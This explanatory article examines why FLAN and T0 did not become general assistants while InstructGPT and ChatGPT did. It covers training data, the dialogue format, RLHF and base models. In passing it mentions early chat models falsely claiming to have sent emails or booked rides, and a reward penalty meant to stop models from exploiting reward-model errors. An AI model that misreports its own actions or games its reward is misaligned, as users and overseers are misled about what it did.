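# Why multitask instruction tuning such as FLAN and T0 did not produce a ChatGPT-like assistant

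## What FLAN, T0, InstructGPT and ChatGPT were trained on

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a language model on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer, so that it can carry out instructions it has not seen before. FLAN, from Google Research, and T0, from BigScience, a research collaboration across universities and companies, made the method widely known in 2021. Both projects used templates to rewrite existing academic language datasets as instructions, then trained a model on the resulting tasks. Both models did well on benchmarks outside their training data, but neither became a general assistant. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, and it later released a sibling model, ChatGPT, which did become a general assistant. OpenAI also trained its models on requests and answers, but many of the requests were open-ended, with no single correct answer, such as requests for a story, advice,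 or a list of ideas. It also paid people to write answers and to compare the answers that models produced.

Possible explanations for the difference include the training data, the dialogue format, the reinforcement learning step that OpenAI added, and the underlying models. Testing these explanations requires knowing what each team trained on. The four systems also share many technical components.

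### Base models, demonstrations and comparisons

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, and the FLAN and T0 papers both compared their models with GPT-3.

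A base language model may continue a request instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes an example. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments about other characters, as a page of classroom exercises might continue. InstructGPT began the story. Users of base models had worked around this problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the task.

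Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) attacks the problem with demonstrations, that is, answers written to show the model what a good response looks like. For a request x and a demonstration made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers this quantity:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is a sum over these tokens. It does not measure the quality of the answer as a whole, and it does not reward an equally good answer in other words. FLAN, T0 and the first stage of InstructGPT all use this procedure, but with different pairs of requests and answers.

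OpenAI then collected comparisons, which are human judgements of which of two or more answers to the same request is better. A reward model turns such judgements into a score. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y), and for each pair of answers its training lowers

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer that the person preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of zero means even odds; a gap of one means a chance of about 73% for the answer with the higher score.

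Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model receives a request and writes an answer of its own, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. For each answer, the training raises

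r(x, y) − β log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) )

Here p_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, and p_SFT is the probability that the SFT model assigns to the same answer. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. This is meant to keep it from learning to exploit the reward model's errors with answers that score well but aren't good. This stage of RLHF needs requests but no human-written answers, because the reward model scores the answers in place of a human judge.

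### FLAN: 62 datasets as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used FLAN to test whether training a model on many language tasks phrased as instructions makes it better at kinds of task it was not trained on. Writing new training data would have taken a lot of labour, so they converted 62 existing public text datasets, which they sorted into twelve clusters by type of task. The clusters include translation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, paraphrase detection, summarization, "closed-book" questions (answered from memory) and natural language inference, also called textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

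For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten templates by hand. A template is a sentence or two of instruction with gaps that a program fills with fields from a data record, such as the text of a review. Most of the ten describe the original task, but up to three reverse it, so a dataset for judging the sentiment of film reviews also yields requests to write a film review. The program formatted each record with a randomly chosen template.

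Wei and colleagues ended each classification prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. Without such a list, a model may express "yes" in many ways, and its probability spreads over all of them, which distorts any test that measures only the probability of the word "yes". In training, they limited inputs to 1,024 tokens and answers to 256. The instructions were short, typically a single sentence, which they list as a limitation of their study.

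FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, Wikipedia and dialogue data. Google had also fine-tuned LaMDA-PT for dialogue to make LaMDA, but FLAN started from the model without that fine-tuning. FLAN's own fine-tuning took little compute. It used at most 30,000 examples per dataset and ran for about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, with fewer than 2% as many training steps as the pretraining.

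Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset from the same cluster. To test entailment, they trained a model on all the other clusters except paraphrase detection, which they left out because it resembles entailment. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the published FLAN results come from several models.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given solved examples. Those counts use the instruction template that scored best on each dataset's development set, so a user who phrased the instruction casually could expect somewhat lower scores. FLAN improved most over its base model, LaMDA-PT, where LaMDA-PT had trouble recognising the task. On French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, while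 GPT-3 scored 21.2 and FLAN averaged 35.5. On OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test of science facts, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.4%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 80.2%. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun reference. Many of those tests ask the model to finish a sentence, which a base model does anyway, and Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not help where the instruction is largely redundant.

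Training on more varied tasks helped. When the researchers held out three clusters of tasks and added the others to the training one at a time, average performance on the held-out clusters rose almost throughout and had not levelled off by the seventh added cluster. Practice on many instructions therefore transferred, with qualifications, to new academic tasks. The researchers used only automatic measures, such as accuracy and overlap with a reference answer, and did not ask people whether they would want FLAN's answers to their own requests.

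### T0: a public pool of prompts

BigScience used the same method to study a different question. Researchers had suspected that GPT-3 could handle new tasks because the web text it was trained on already contained many tasks implicitly, such as pages of trivia questions with answers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) asked whether training explicitly on such tasks would give a much smaller model the same ability.

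The T0 team built a templating language and a tool for writing prompts, then issued an open call to the research community. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. Otherwise, the organisers encouraged variety and creativity. For a paraphrase dataset, one contributor wrote a prompt about a website administrator who wants to know whether two posted questions are the same and can be merged. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets at the time of the paper. Like FLAN's templates, some of the prompts change the original task, for instance by asking for a document that would fit a given summary. The organisers left out languages other than English, programming languages and potentially harmful content.

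T0 was trained on 39 of these datasets, and two extended versions, T0+ and T0++, were trained on 49 and 55. All three started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google encoder-decoder model in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the answer, and the model never learns to generate the input. Google had first trained T5 to restore passages removed from web text, and then for a while on ordinary next-token prediction. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned T5 with the standard supervised loss and, like the FLAN team, cut inputs at 1,024 tokens and answers at 256.

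The FLAN team trained a separate model for each held-out cluster, while the T0 team trained a single model and held out four kinds of task. These were entailment, sentence completion, deciding what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. The team chose entailment partly because people can do it without training. On the 11 datasets in these four groups, T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on nine, although the largest GPT-3 is about 16 times its size. The comparison probably favoured GPT-3, because its figures came from a single prompt per dataset while T0's were medians over many prompts. When the T0 team ran GPT-3 on one entailment dataset with ten prompts, nine of them gave results close to guessing. On 14 harder tasks from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark, at least one version of T0 beat all of Google's baseline models on 13.

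The two datasets where T0 fell short of GPT-3, Winogrande and HellaSwag, can both be written as unfinished sentences. When the team removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's accuracy rose from about 34% to 58%, consistent with the FLAN team's conclusion about redundant instructions. The two groups disagreed about the value of rewording the same task. Wei and colleagues found that going from one template per dataset to ten made almost no difference, while Sanh and colleagues found that more prompts per dataset improved median scores on most held-out datasets. The T0 team suggested that the results may have differed because its prompts were more diverse than Google's, but left the question for later work.

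To test T0 on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers computed the probability the model gave each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so T0 did not have to write anything. Its scores on the held-out tasks are therefore good evidence that it could tell what an instruction called for, but they don't show how well it would do an assistant's work, such as writing a letter.

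### InstructGPT: customers' requests and forty contractors

Developers were sending prompts to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and the answers often ignored what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues set out to make the model act on the intentions behind such prompts. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely candidates agreed with the researchers on rankings of answers and how well they wrote answers to sensitive requests. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and settled edge cases with the contractors in a shared chat room, but two contractors still agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

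At first, OpenAI had few real instructions to train on, because GPT-3 handled plain instructions badly and people seldom sent them. It asked the contractors to write some. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and requests based on the uses that applicants to the API's waiting list had described. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it on the API as a beta version in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, then supplied real requests, and OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information, limited each user to 200 prompts, and tested only on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

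Training then went through three steps. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of a larger set of requests, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model. Each step had its own set of requests:

| Training set | What the contractors supplied | Requests written by contractors | Requests from customers |
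|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A demonstration for each request | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers for each request | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers therefore wrote few of the requests in the demonstrations but most of those in the later steps. The SFT set is also less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made many of its items by reusing an instruction and changing which of its worked examples they showed. The rankings contained more information than the number of requests suggests, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

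Ouyang and colleagues count fewer than 13,000 demonstrations in InstructGPT's training data, compared with 1.2 million training items in FLAN and 96 million in the largest version of T0. A larger number of examples does not explain why InstructGPT was a better assistant.

The mix of requests is what sets the data apart most plainly. The contractors labelled the requests in the reward-model set by use:

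| Use | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing a text to order) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text or list of options) | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of these requests, and classification, which makes up much of the academic benchmarks, accounts for 3.5%. The requests used for PPO had a similar distribution, but the percentages do not apply to the demonstrations, most of which answered prompts that contractors had made up. In the "chat" requests, the customer typed the start of a conversation as ordinary text, sometimes under a line saying that a helpful AI assistant was taking part. InstructGPT's training therefore included some dialogue,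 though OpenAI did not format the data as turns between a user and an assistant.

Most of the demonstrations were short. Their median length was 18 tokens when contractors wrote the request and 39 when customers did, and three quarters of those for customers had no more than 88. A few ran to 2,048 tokens, but most would have fit under the 256-token cap in FLAN and T0, so the cap can explain little of the gap between the systems. The kind of answer is more likely to explain it.

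OpenAI's contractors also had to judge what made a good response. When they wrote demonstrations, they had to infer what the user meant and skip requests whose purpose was unclear. When they labelled training data, they put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness. For borderline cases in those evaluations, OpenAI told them to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help with the task. Task collections don't involve such judgements, because their answers come from the original datasets.

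Academic tasks still influenced InstructGPT's training. The reward model started from a small GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on public datasets such as BoolQ and Winogrande. OpenAI said this was mostly for historical reasons and that starting from other models gave similar results. Reinforcement learning with PPO alone made the models worse than GPT-3 on several academic benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. OpenAI reduced this decline by also training the models on next-token prediction, using GPT-3's original data, during reinforcement learning. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

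The whole procedure took much less computation than pretraining. The largest SFT model required 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the largest model trained with reinforcement learning required 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred InstructGPT, by a wide margin, to copies of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections.

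### An entailment item beside a request for advice

Entailment datasets contain thousands of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. In an invented example, the premise is "The museum closes at five on Sunday afternoons", the hypothesis is "Visitors can enter the museum at eight on a Sunday evening", and the label is "contradiction". A template in the T0 paper turns the pair into a question that asks whether, if the premise is true, it is also true that visitors can enter at eight. FLAN's templates word the question differently and add OPTIONS with a list of answers, here "yes", "maybe" and "no". The model is trained to answer with the single word "no".

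In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from this item only through its answer, which is about one token long. Training raises the probability of "no" after that prompt and strengthens the habits of reading two statements, picking from the list and stopping. The item has the great advantage of an indisputable answer, but it contains no information on how to open an answer, how much to explain, or what to do if the reader seems to need something else.

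For InstructGPT, the corresponding item might be "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble customers' requests. OpenAI did not publish a demonstration for it, but a contractor could have suggested asking for a project outside one's usual duties, finding a mentor, taking a course, writing down which parts of the job used to be enjoyable, and going on holiday, with a sentence on each. That answer would be dozens of tokens long, and the loss applies to all of them. This trains the model to give exactly five items, keep them practical, address the person who asked, and stop when the list is complete.

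The model also learns accidental features of the demonstration. Another contractor would have named five other ideas, and the loss would have pushed the model towards those instead. A demonstration for an open-ended request is one of many good answers, and supervised fine-tuning does not separate the features that make it good from the rest. Comparisons suit these requests better. A person who could not write an ideal answer can often say which of several is more useful, and the reward model can learn what the preferred answers have in common. For the museum item, a ranking would add nothing to the label, since every answer is either right or wrong. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to matter more for open-ended requests than for a task collection, though it does not show by how much.

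The training data for FLAN and InstructGPT differed in proportions. FLAN models got some practice at writing, because their data included translation and summarization, and its reversed templates asked for whole reviews. InstructGPT models got some practice at classifying, since OpenAI gave its contractors "Give the sentiment for a tweet" as an example of an instruction they might write, with "Positive" or "Negative" as the answer. The data differed most in how many requests it contained like the one about a career. Customers sent OpenAI many of these, but academic datasets seldom contain them because no automatic measure can mark the answers.

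### ChatGPT: the same method with dialogues

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, it described the model as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with small differences in data collection. For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could consult model-written suggestions as they composed the replies, so some of the wording in the demonstrations may have come from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. A standalone request, like the one for five ideas, became the user's turn, and its demonstration became the assistant's reply.

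OpenAI also collected its comparisons from conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked a message the model had written, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The rankings could therefore reflect how well a reply fitted the earlier conversation, which one-off requests rarely test. OpenAI then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. ChatGPT was wordy at release. OpenAI attributed this partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimization, which the penalty term in InstructGPT's training was meant to limit.

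OpenAI's ChatGPT post does not include the number of dialogues or comparisons or a breakdown of topics, so ChatGPT's data cannot be compared in detail with InstructGPT's. The base model was also new, a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI therefore changed the demonstrations, the text format and the base model at the same time between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, while keeping much the same reinforcement learning method. It did not report how much each change contributed.

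## Four explanations and who holds them

Several people who built these systems have said why they think OpenAI's models became general assistants while FLAN and T0 did not. They emphasize the training data, the dialogue format, learning from feedback on the model's own answers, and the underlying model, and most cite more than one of these. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT and helped invent PPO, has argued for three of these four explanations.

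### The training data

OpenAI's own researchers make the main case that the data was responsible. Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why their contractors preferred InstructGPT to copies of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections. One is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarization and translation. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, far less than open-ended writing. Open question answering was two thirds of that 18%, which left about 6% for classification and closed question answering, the tasks most like an entailment item.

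The other reason is variety. Ouyang and colleagues thought it hard for public datasets to reach a very high diversity of inputs, at least of the kinds that real users care about. A task collection could contain the right share of writing tasks and still be narrow if those tasks were several hundred thousand summaries of news articles. Using ten templates per dataset changes the wording of the requests but not the task. They still expected the broadest instruction-following model to combine academic data with data from real users.

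Academic groups could not easily have copied OpenAI's data, because OpenAI trained on requests from customers of its product. *Self-Instruct* (2022), a paper about having a language model write its own training instructions, describes InstructGPT as trained on private user data and human labels. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which introduced a collection of 1,616 academic tasks, reports that companies had released so little of their data that outsiders could hardly study its role.

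Wei and colleagues wanted better results on academic tasks, not an assistant. Yi Tay, a Google researcher who worked on later FLAN models, acknowledged in the blog post *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* that Flan learned mainly from academic tasks with short, traditional outputs. He summed this up as "academic tasks for academic tasks".

If the mix of requests a model is trained on decides what it is good at, a model trained on academic tasks should do better on academic tests. *Super-NaturalInstructions* reports that its 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 unseen English tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer, so it favours a model that has learned to write as tersely as the references. The result therefore fits the data explanation but doesn't prove much about the quality of the answers.

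Tay also reported a finding that fits the data explanation less well. In human evaluations of Google's expanded FLAN, the training still made models more usable for open-ended generation, including creative writing and explanation, so some of the benefit carried over to requests that academic datasets seldom contain. The data explanation would be much weaker if researchers fine-tuned two copies of one base model by the same supervised procedure, one on a task collection and the other on open-ended requests, and people liked the two about equally.

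### The dialogue format

Schulman made the case for dialogue in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said OpenAI had two parallel lines of work. The older one produced the instruct models, which he described as something like base models that were a little easier to use.

The chat work grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project on answering questions with the help of a web browser. People who ask questions tend to ask follow-ups, and a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, so the team decided that the next version should hold conversations. Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman saw them as specialized for chat, good at playing a character but of little practical use for tasks such as revising code.

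Schulman's team worked on a chat assistant for most of 2022. It tested the assistant with friends and family, and made browsing less prominent after seeing how much the model already knew. GPT-4 finished training that August, and the instruct line, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort, produced its first fine-tuned versions. They were sometimes amazing, but they also invented facts and occasionally gave answers that Schulman called unhinged. Staff were excited enough to forget about chat for a while. The chat team carried on and eventually merged the instruct and chat datasets to combine their strengths.

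Schulman argues that dialogue gave both the model and the people who label its data a clearer task. He considers the instruct models' task, which amounted to "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", poorly defined for the model and confusing for the labelers. According to Ouyang and colleagues, an OpenAI customer might ask for a story about a wise frog, supply two frog stories as examples, or type the start of a frog story and stop. A contractor who receives the last of these has to decide whether to continue the story, comment on it or ask what the customer wants. If contractors decide differently, their demonstrations train the model to behave inconsistently. With chat, Schulman said, people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, and the model acquired a more coherent personality as a result.

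A coherent personality may also help a model generalize from fewer examples. Early versions of the chat model would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. The team added a small number of examples (about 30, as Schulman remembered it) in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things, and the model then stopped claiming many abilities that the examples did not mention. Schulman has also seen that a model fine-tuned only on English data usually behaves well in Spanish, which he thinks is because it picks up the helpful persona. FLAN's million or so examples share no such persona, since translations, sentiment labels and entailment judgements have little in common that would suggest a single speaker.

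Others on the team also credited the dialogue data. Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. One of them, Liam Fedus, said that conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman added that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from its predecessors on standard benchmarks, but that it was easier to use and quicker to infer what a user wanted. They had seen the models side by side, but they gave impressions rather than measurements.

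Schulman's argument concerns how the dialogue format affects the people who write the data. The format could also help when the model is used, through a chat wrapper, which is text placed around a user's message to present it as part of a conversation with an assistant. Schulman conceded to Patel that another instruct model, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" in a chat wrapper. That model was good at prose and poetry, but weaker on factual accuracy and on knowing its own limits. If he is right, the dialogue data added a valuable refinement to a model that was already close to ChatGPT, which weakens his own case. He offered this as a judgement and did not describe a test.

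A conversational format was not enough by itself. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped, according to the Khaleej Times report *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. BlenderBot differed from ChatGPT in many other ways, so its failure is weak evidence of how much the format contributed. A better test would change only the layout of the training material. The format explanation would be much weaker if a model trained on standalone requests did as well as one trained on the same requests as dialogue, or if FLAN's tasks, laid out as conversations, still produced an unhelpful model.

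### Learning from the model's own answers

Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of fine-tuning on answers written by people, because a model struggles to fit even very good answers perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, he would have wanted several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the edited versions, which he said "looks a bit more like RL".

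This explanation depends on who writes the answers in the training data. RLHF uses the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses answers people write, which may be beyond what the model can produce. For example, a contractor who grew up in a small town might answer a question about its history with names and dates from memory. Those facts may not have been in the model's earlier training data, and one example is a poor way to teach them. The model can still pick up the habit of supplying precise names and dates. An editor who starts from the model's own answer would keep the sound parts and replace an invented date with a plainer statement. The result stays close to what the model would have written, so the model can learn it more easily.

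A second difference arises as the answer gets longer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after human-written text. In use, it continues from its own text, which may already contain a mistake or awkward phrasing. Training on its own outputs prepares it for this.

With the penalty term that OpenAI used, the mathematics of RLHF also makes clear what the method can and cannot do. The distribution of answers that maximizes OpenAI's objective is

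p_RL(y | x) ∝ p_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The trained model can give the same answers as the SFT model, but the probability of each one changes by a factor that grows with its score. For example, an SFT model might give a sound answer 20% of the time, and the reward model might score sound answers one point higher than flawed ones. With β at 0.5, the odds of a sound answer then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share goes from 20% to about 65%. An answer the SFT model would never give still has zero probability. PPO only approximates this optimum, and the reward model makes mistakes, but in general feedback makes a model's better answers more frequent and depends on earlier training to make them possible. Nathan Lambert, in his lecture slides on RLHF, likewise calls supervised fine-tuning a foundation that the later stage still needs.

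Editing only gives the model a better answer to copy, while a comparison also marks another of the model's answers as worse. Editing needs a person for every answer in every round, whereas a reward model can score as many answers as the developers can generate.

The textbook argument for feedback is that the supervised loss does not weigh errors by how serious they are. Krishna and Ma (2026) point out in their University of Washington lecture, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that it is hard to define what makes one piece of open-ended writing better than another, or how heavily to weigh different errors. Under the supervised loss, an unexpected synonym can be penalized as heavily as a wrong dose in medical advice. Ouyang and colleagues found a sign of this mismatch between loss and quality in their own training. After one pass through the demonstrations, their SFT models began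 to do worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, but the researchers trained for 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

Comparisons can also shape a model in ways nobody planned. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the team had not explicitly given ChatGPT its habit of opening with "As a language model trained by OpenAI." Raters had ranked such answers highly. Feedback strengthens whatever raters like, including habits that become annoying with repetition, as this one did.

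Heaven called RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce". The claim would fail if one round of supervised fine-tuning on good human-written answers produced a model that people rated as highly as one trained with RLHF. Success with repeated editing would refute only people who think the reinforcement learning algorithm itself is essential, not Schulman, who expected such editing to work. Distillation, or training one model on answers from another, usually stronger, model, also complicates the test, because a model trained on an RLHF model's answers has benefited indirectly from human feedback.

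### The underlying model

A strong base model may explain why so little assistant training was enough. Schulman recalled that GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, was already good at language and code, and that his team quickly noticed how well it could help programmers. He also said that developers can get a weak model to do almost anything with enough data, but they may have to put a lot of effort into each skill. A stronger model may do the right thing with little or no training for it. On this view, the 30 or so examples about sending emails worked because the model was good enough to generalize from them.

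Wei and colleagues found that FLAN's instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for their two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that the training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity. But T0 generalized to new tasks with only 11 billion parameters, so size cannot be the full explanation.

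Size also explains little of the difference between FLAN and InstructGPT, since FLAN's base model was not much smaller than GPT-3. On requests like those of OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, so fine-tuning mattered more than size on those requests.

The base model is a more plausible explanation for the step from InstructGPT to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's staff played down its role even there. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Fedus said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT were fine-tuned from the same language model, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, where Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3. Fedus was probably thinking of a later instruct model than those in the paper, since Heaven's article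 describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5. The Khaleej Times reported that some employees worried the public would find a chatbot built on a two-year-old model boring.

If developers had access to nearly the same models for most of a year and ChatGPT still came as a surprise, a strong base model was not sufficient, though it may have been necessary. The surprise is also an unreliable measure of quality, because OpenAI had marketed the earlier models to developers rather than the public. A chat website open to anyone reached far more people, and Leike said the team did not understand why it spread as it did.

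Schulman's remarks about GPT-4 also point away from pretraining. Patel observed that the 2024 version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points above the original on the Elo scale, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences. That means it would win roughly 64% of comparisons with the original. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, meaning everything done after pretraining, including better data and more rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use. The strongest evidence against the underlying-model explanation would be an older or much smaller base model that people rated close to the best assistants after the right fine-tuning, or a weak and a strong base model that came out about equal after the same fine-tuning.

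### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test. Schulman's case for dialogue is partly a case about data, because the format changes what contractors write. Feedback can only promote answers that the base model and the demonstrations have put within reach. An experiment can tell the causes apart only if it changes one and holds the others fixed. Taken as the main cause, each would lead to different results:

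| Experiment | Training data | Dialogue format | Feedback | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune one base model on a task collection or on open-ended requests | Open-ended requests win clearly | Small gap unless one set is in dialogue form | Small gap; both fall well short of RLHF | Small gap |
| Keep academic requests but rewrite the answers in an assistant's style | Limited gain, because the requests still lack variety | Large gain if the answers read like chat replies | Large gain only if an RLHF model writes the answers | Small gain |
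| Put a chat wrapper around a base model without fine-tuning it | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain | Gain grows with the strength of the model |
| Add RLHF to a model that already has good demonstrations | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Give weak and strong base models the same fine-tuning | Similar ratings | Similar ratings | Similar ratings | Strong model wins clearly |

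## OpenAI's 2022 comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0

OpenAI ran the most direct test of the data explanation before ChatGPT existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and had contractors compare their answers with InstructGPT's. All the models started from the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so differences in the underlying model can't explain the outcome. The results show how the FLAN and T0 data affected GPT-3, not how the original FLAN and T0 models performed, which Google and BigScience built from LaMDA-PT and T5.

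### How OpenAI set up the comparison

The largest T0 collection is about 80 times the size of FLAN's, so OpenAI sampled about a million examples from it to make the two comparable. OpenAI showed each example to the model only once, but trained the SFT model on its 12,725 demonstrations 16 times.

OpenAI used its reward model to decide how long to train the FLAN and T0 models. It saved checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in training) and used the reward model to score each one's answers to a set of validation requests. The FLAN-tuned model's score leveled off after about 400,000 examples, and OpenAI concluded that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings. For the human evaluation, it used the highest-scoring checkpoint of each model, both of which had been trained on 896,000 examples.

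Choosing checkpoints this way helped FLAN and T0, because it selected the version that OpenAI's contractors were most likely to prefer instead of the one with the best academic scores. OpenAI chose its SFT model by the same rule. But the reward model had learned mostly from rankings of answers written by OpenAI's own supervised models, so it may have scored a FLAN-tuned model's answers less accurately. OpenAI also tuned the SFT model more thoroughly. It tried five learning rates (the size of each training step) for SFT at this scale and searched for the best number of passes through the data, but tried only two learning rates for FLAN and T0. This probably gave SFT a slight advantage.

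OpenAI tested the models on 3,196 prompts from API customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to each prompt. OpenAI calculated each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which it chose as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range.

### The win rates

InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, while the FLAN-tuned model won 29.8% and the T0-tuned model 26.8%, each with a margin of error of two percentage points. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79% of the time, with a margin of error of four points.

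The introduction to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the SFT model. They were clearly worse, losing about seven in ten comparisons with SFT, and SFT's lead over them was nearly as large as InstructGPT's lead over SFT. The introduction to the later conference version keeps the phrase but omits the three win rates, so its readers could easily miss how much the supervised data had mattered.

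Fine-tuning on 896,000 academic examples raised both models' scores above plain GPT-3's on the 1-to-7 scale. But they scored only about as well as GPT-3 did when a well-chosen few-shot prompt was placed before the customer's request. Two OpenAI researchers found this prompt in a competition. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and the one that led to the highest reward-model score won.

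The head-to-head results are consistent with this. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, also with a margin of four points. That range (67% to 75%) overlaps with the range for how often they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model (74% to 82%).

This makes it likely that much of what GPT-3 gained from the FLAN data, at least on customers' requests, was a tendency to treat text as a task to carry out, which a few solved examples can also bring out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, similarly described the company's own training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. InstructGPT's lead over the prompted GPT-3 suggests that its training drew out considerably more than a good prompt did.

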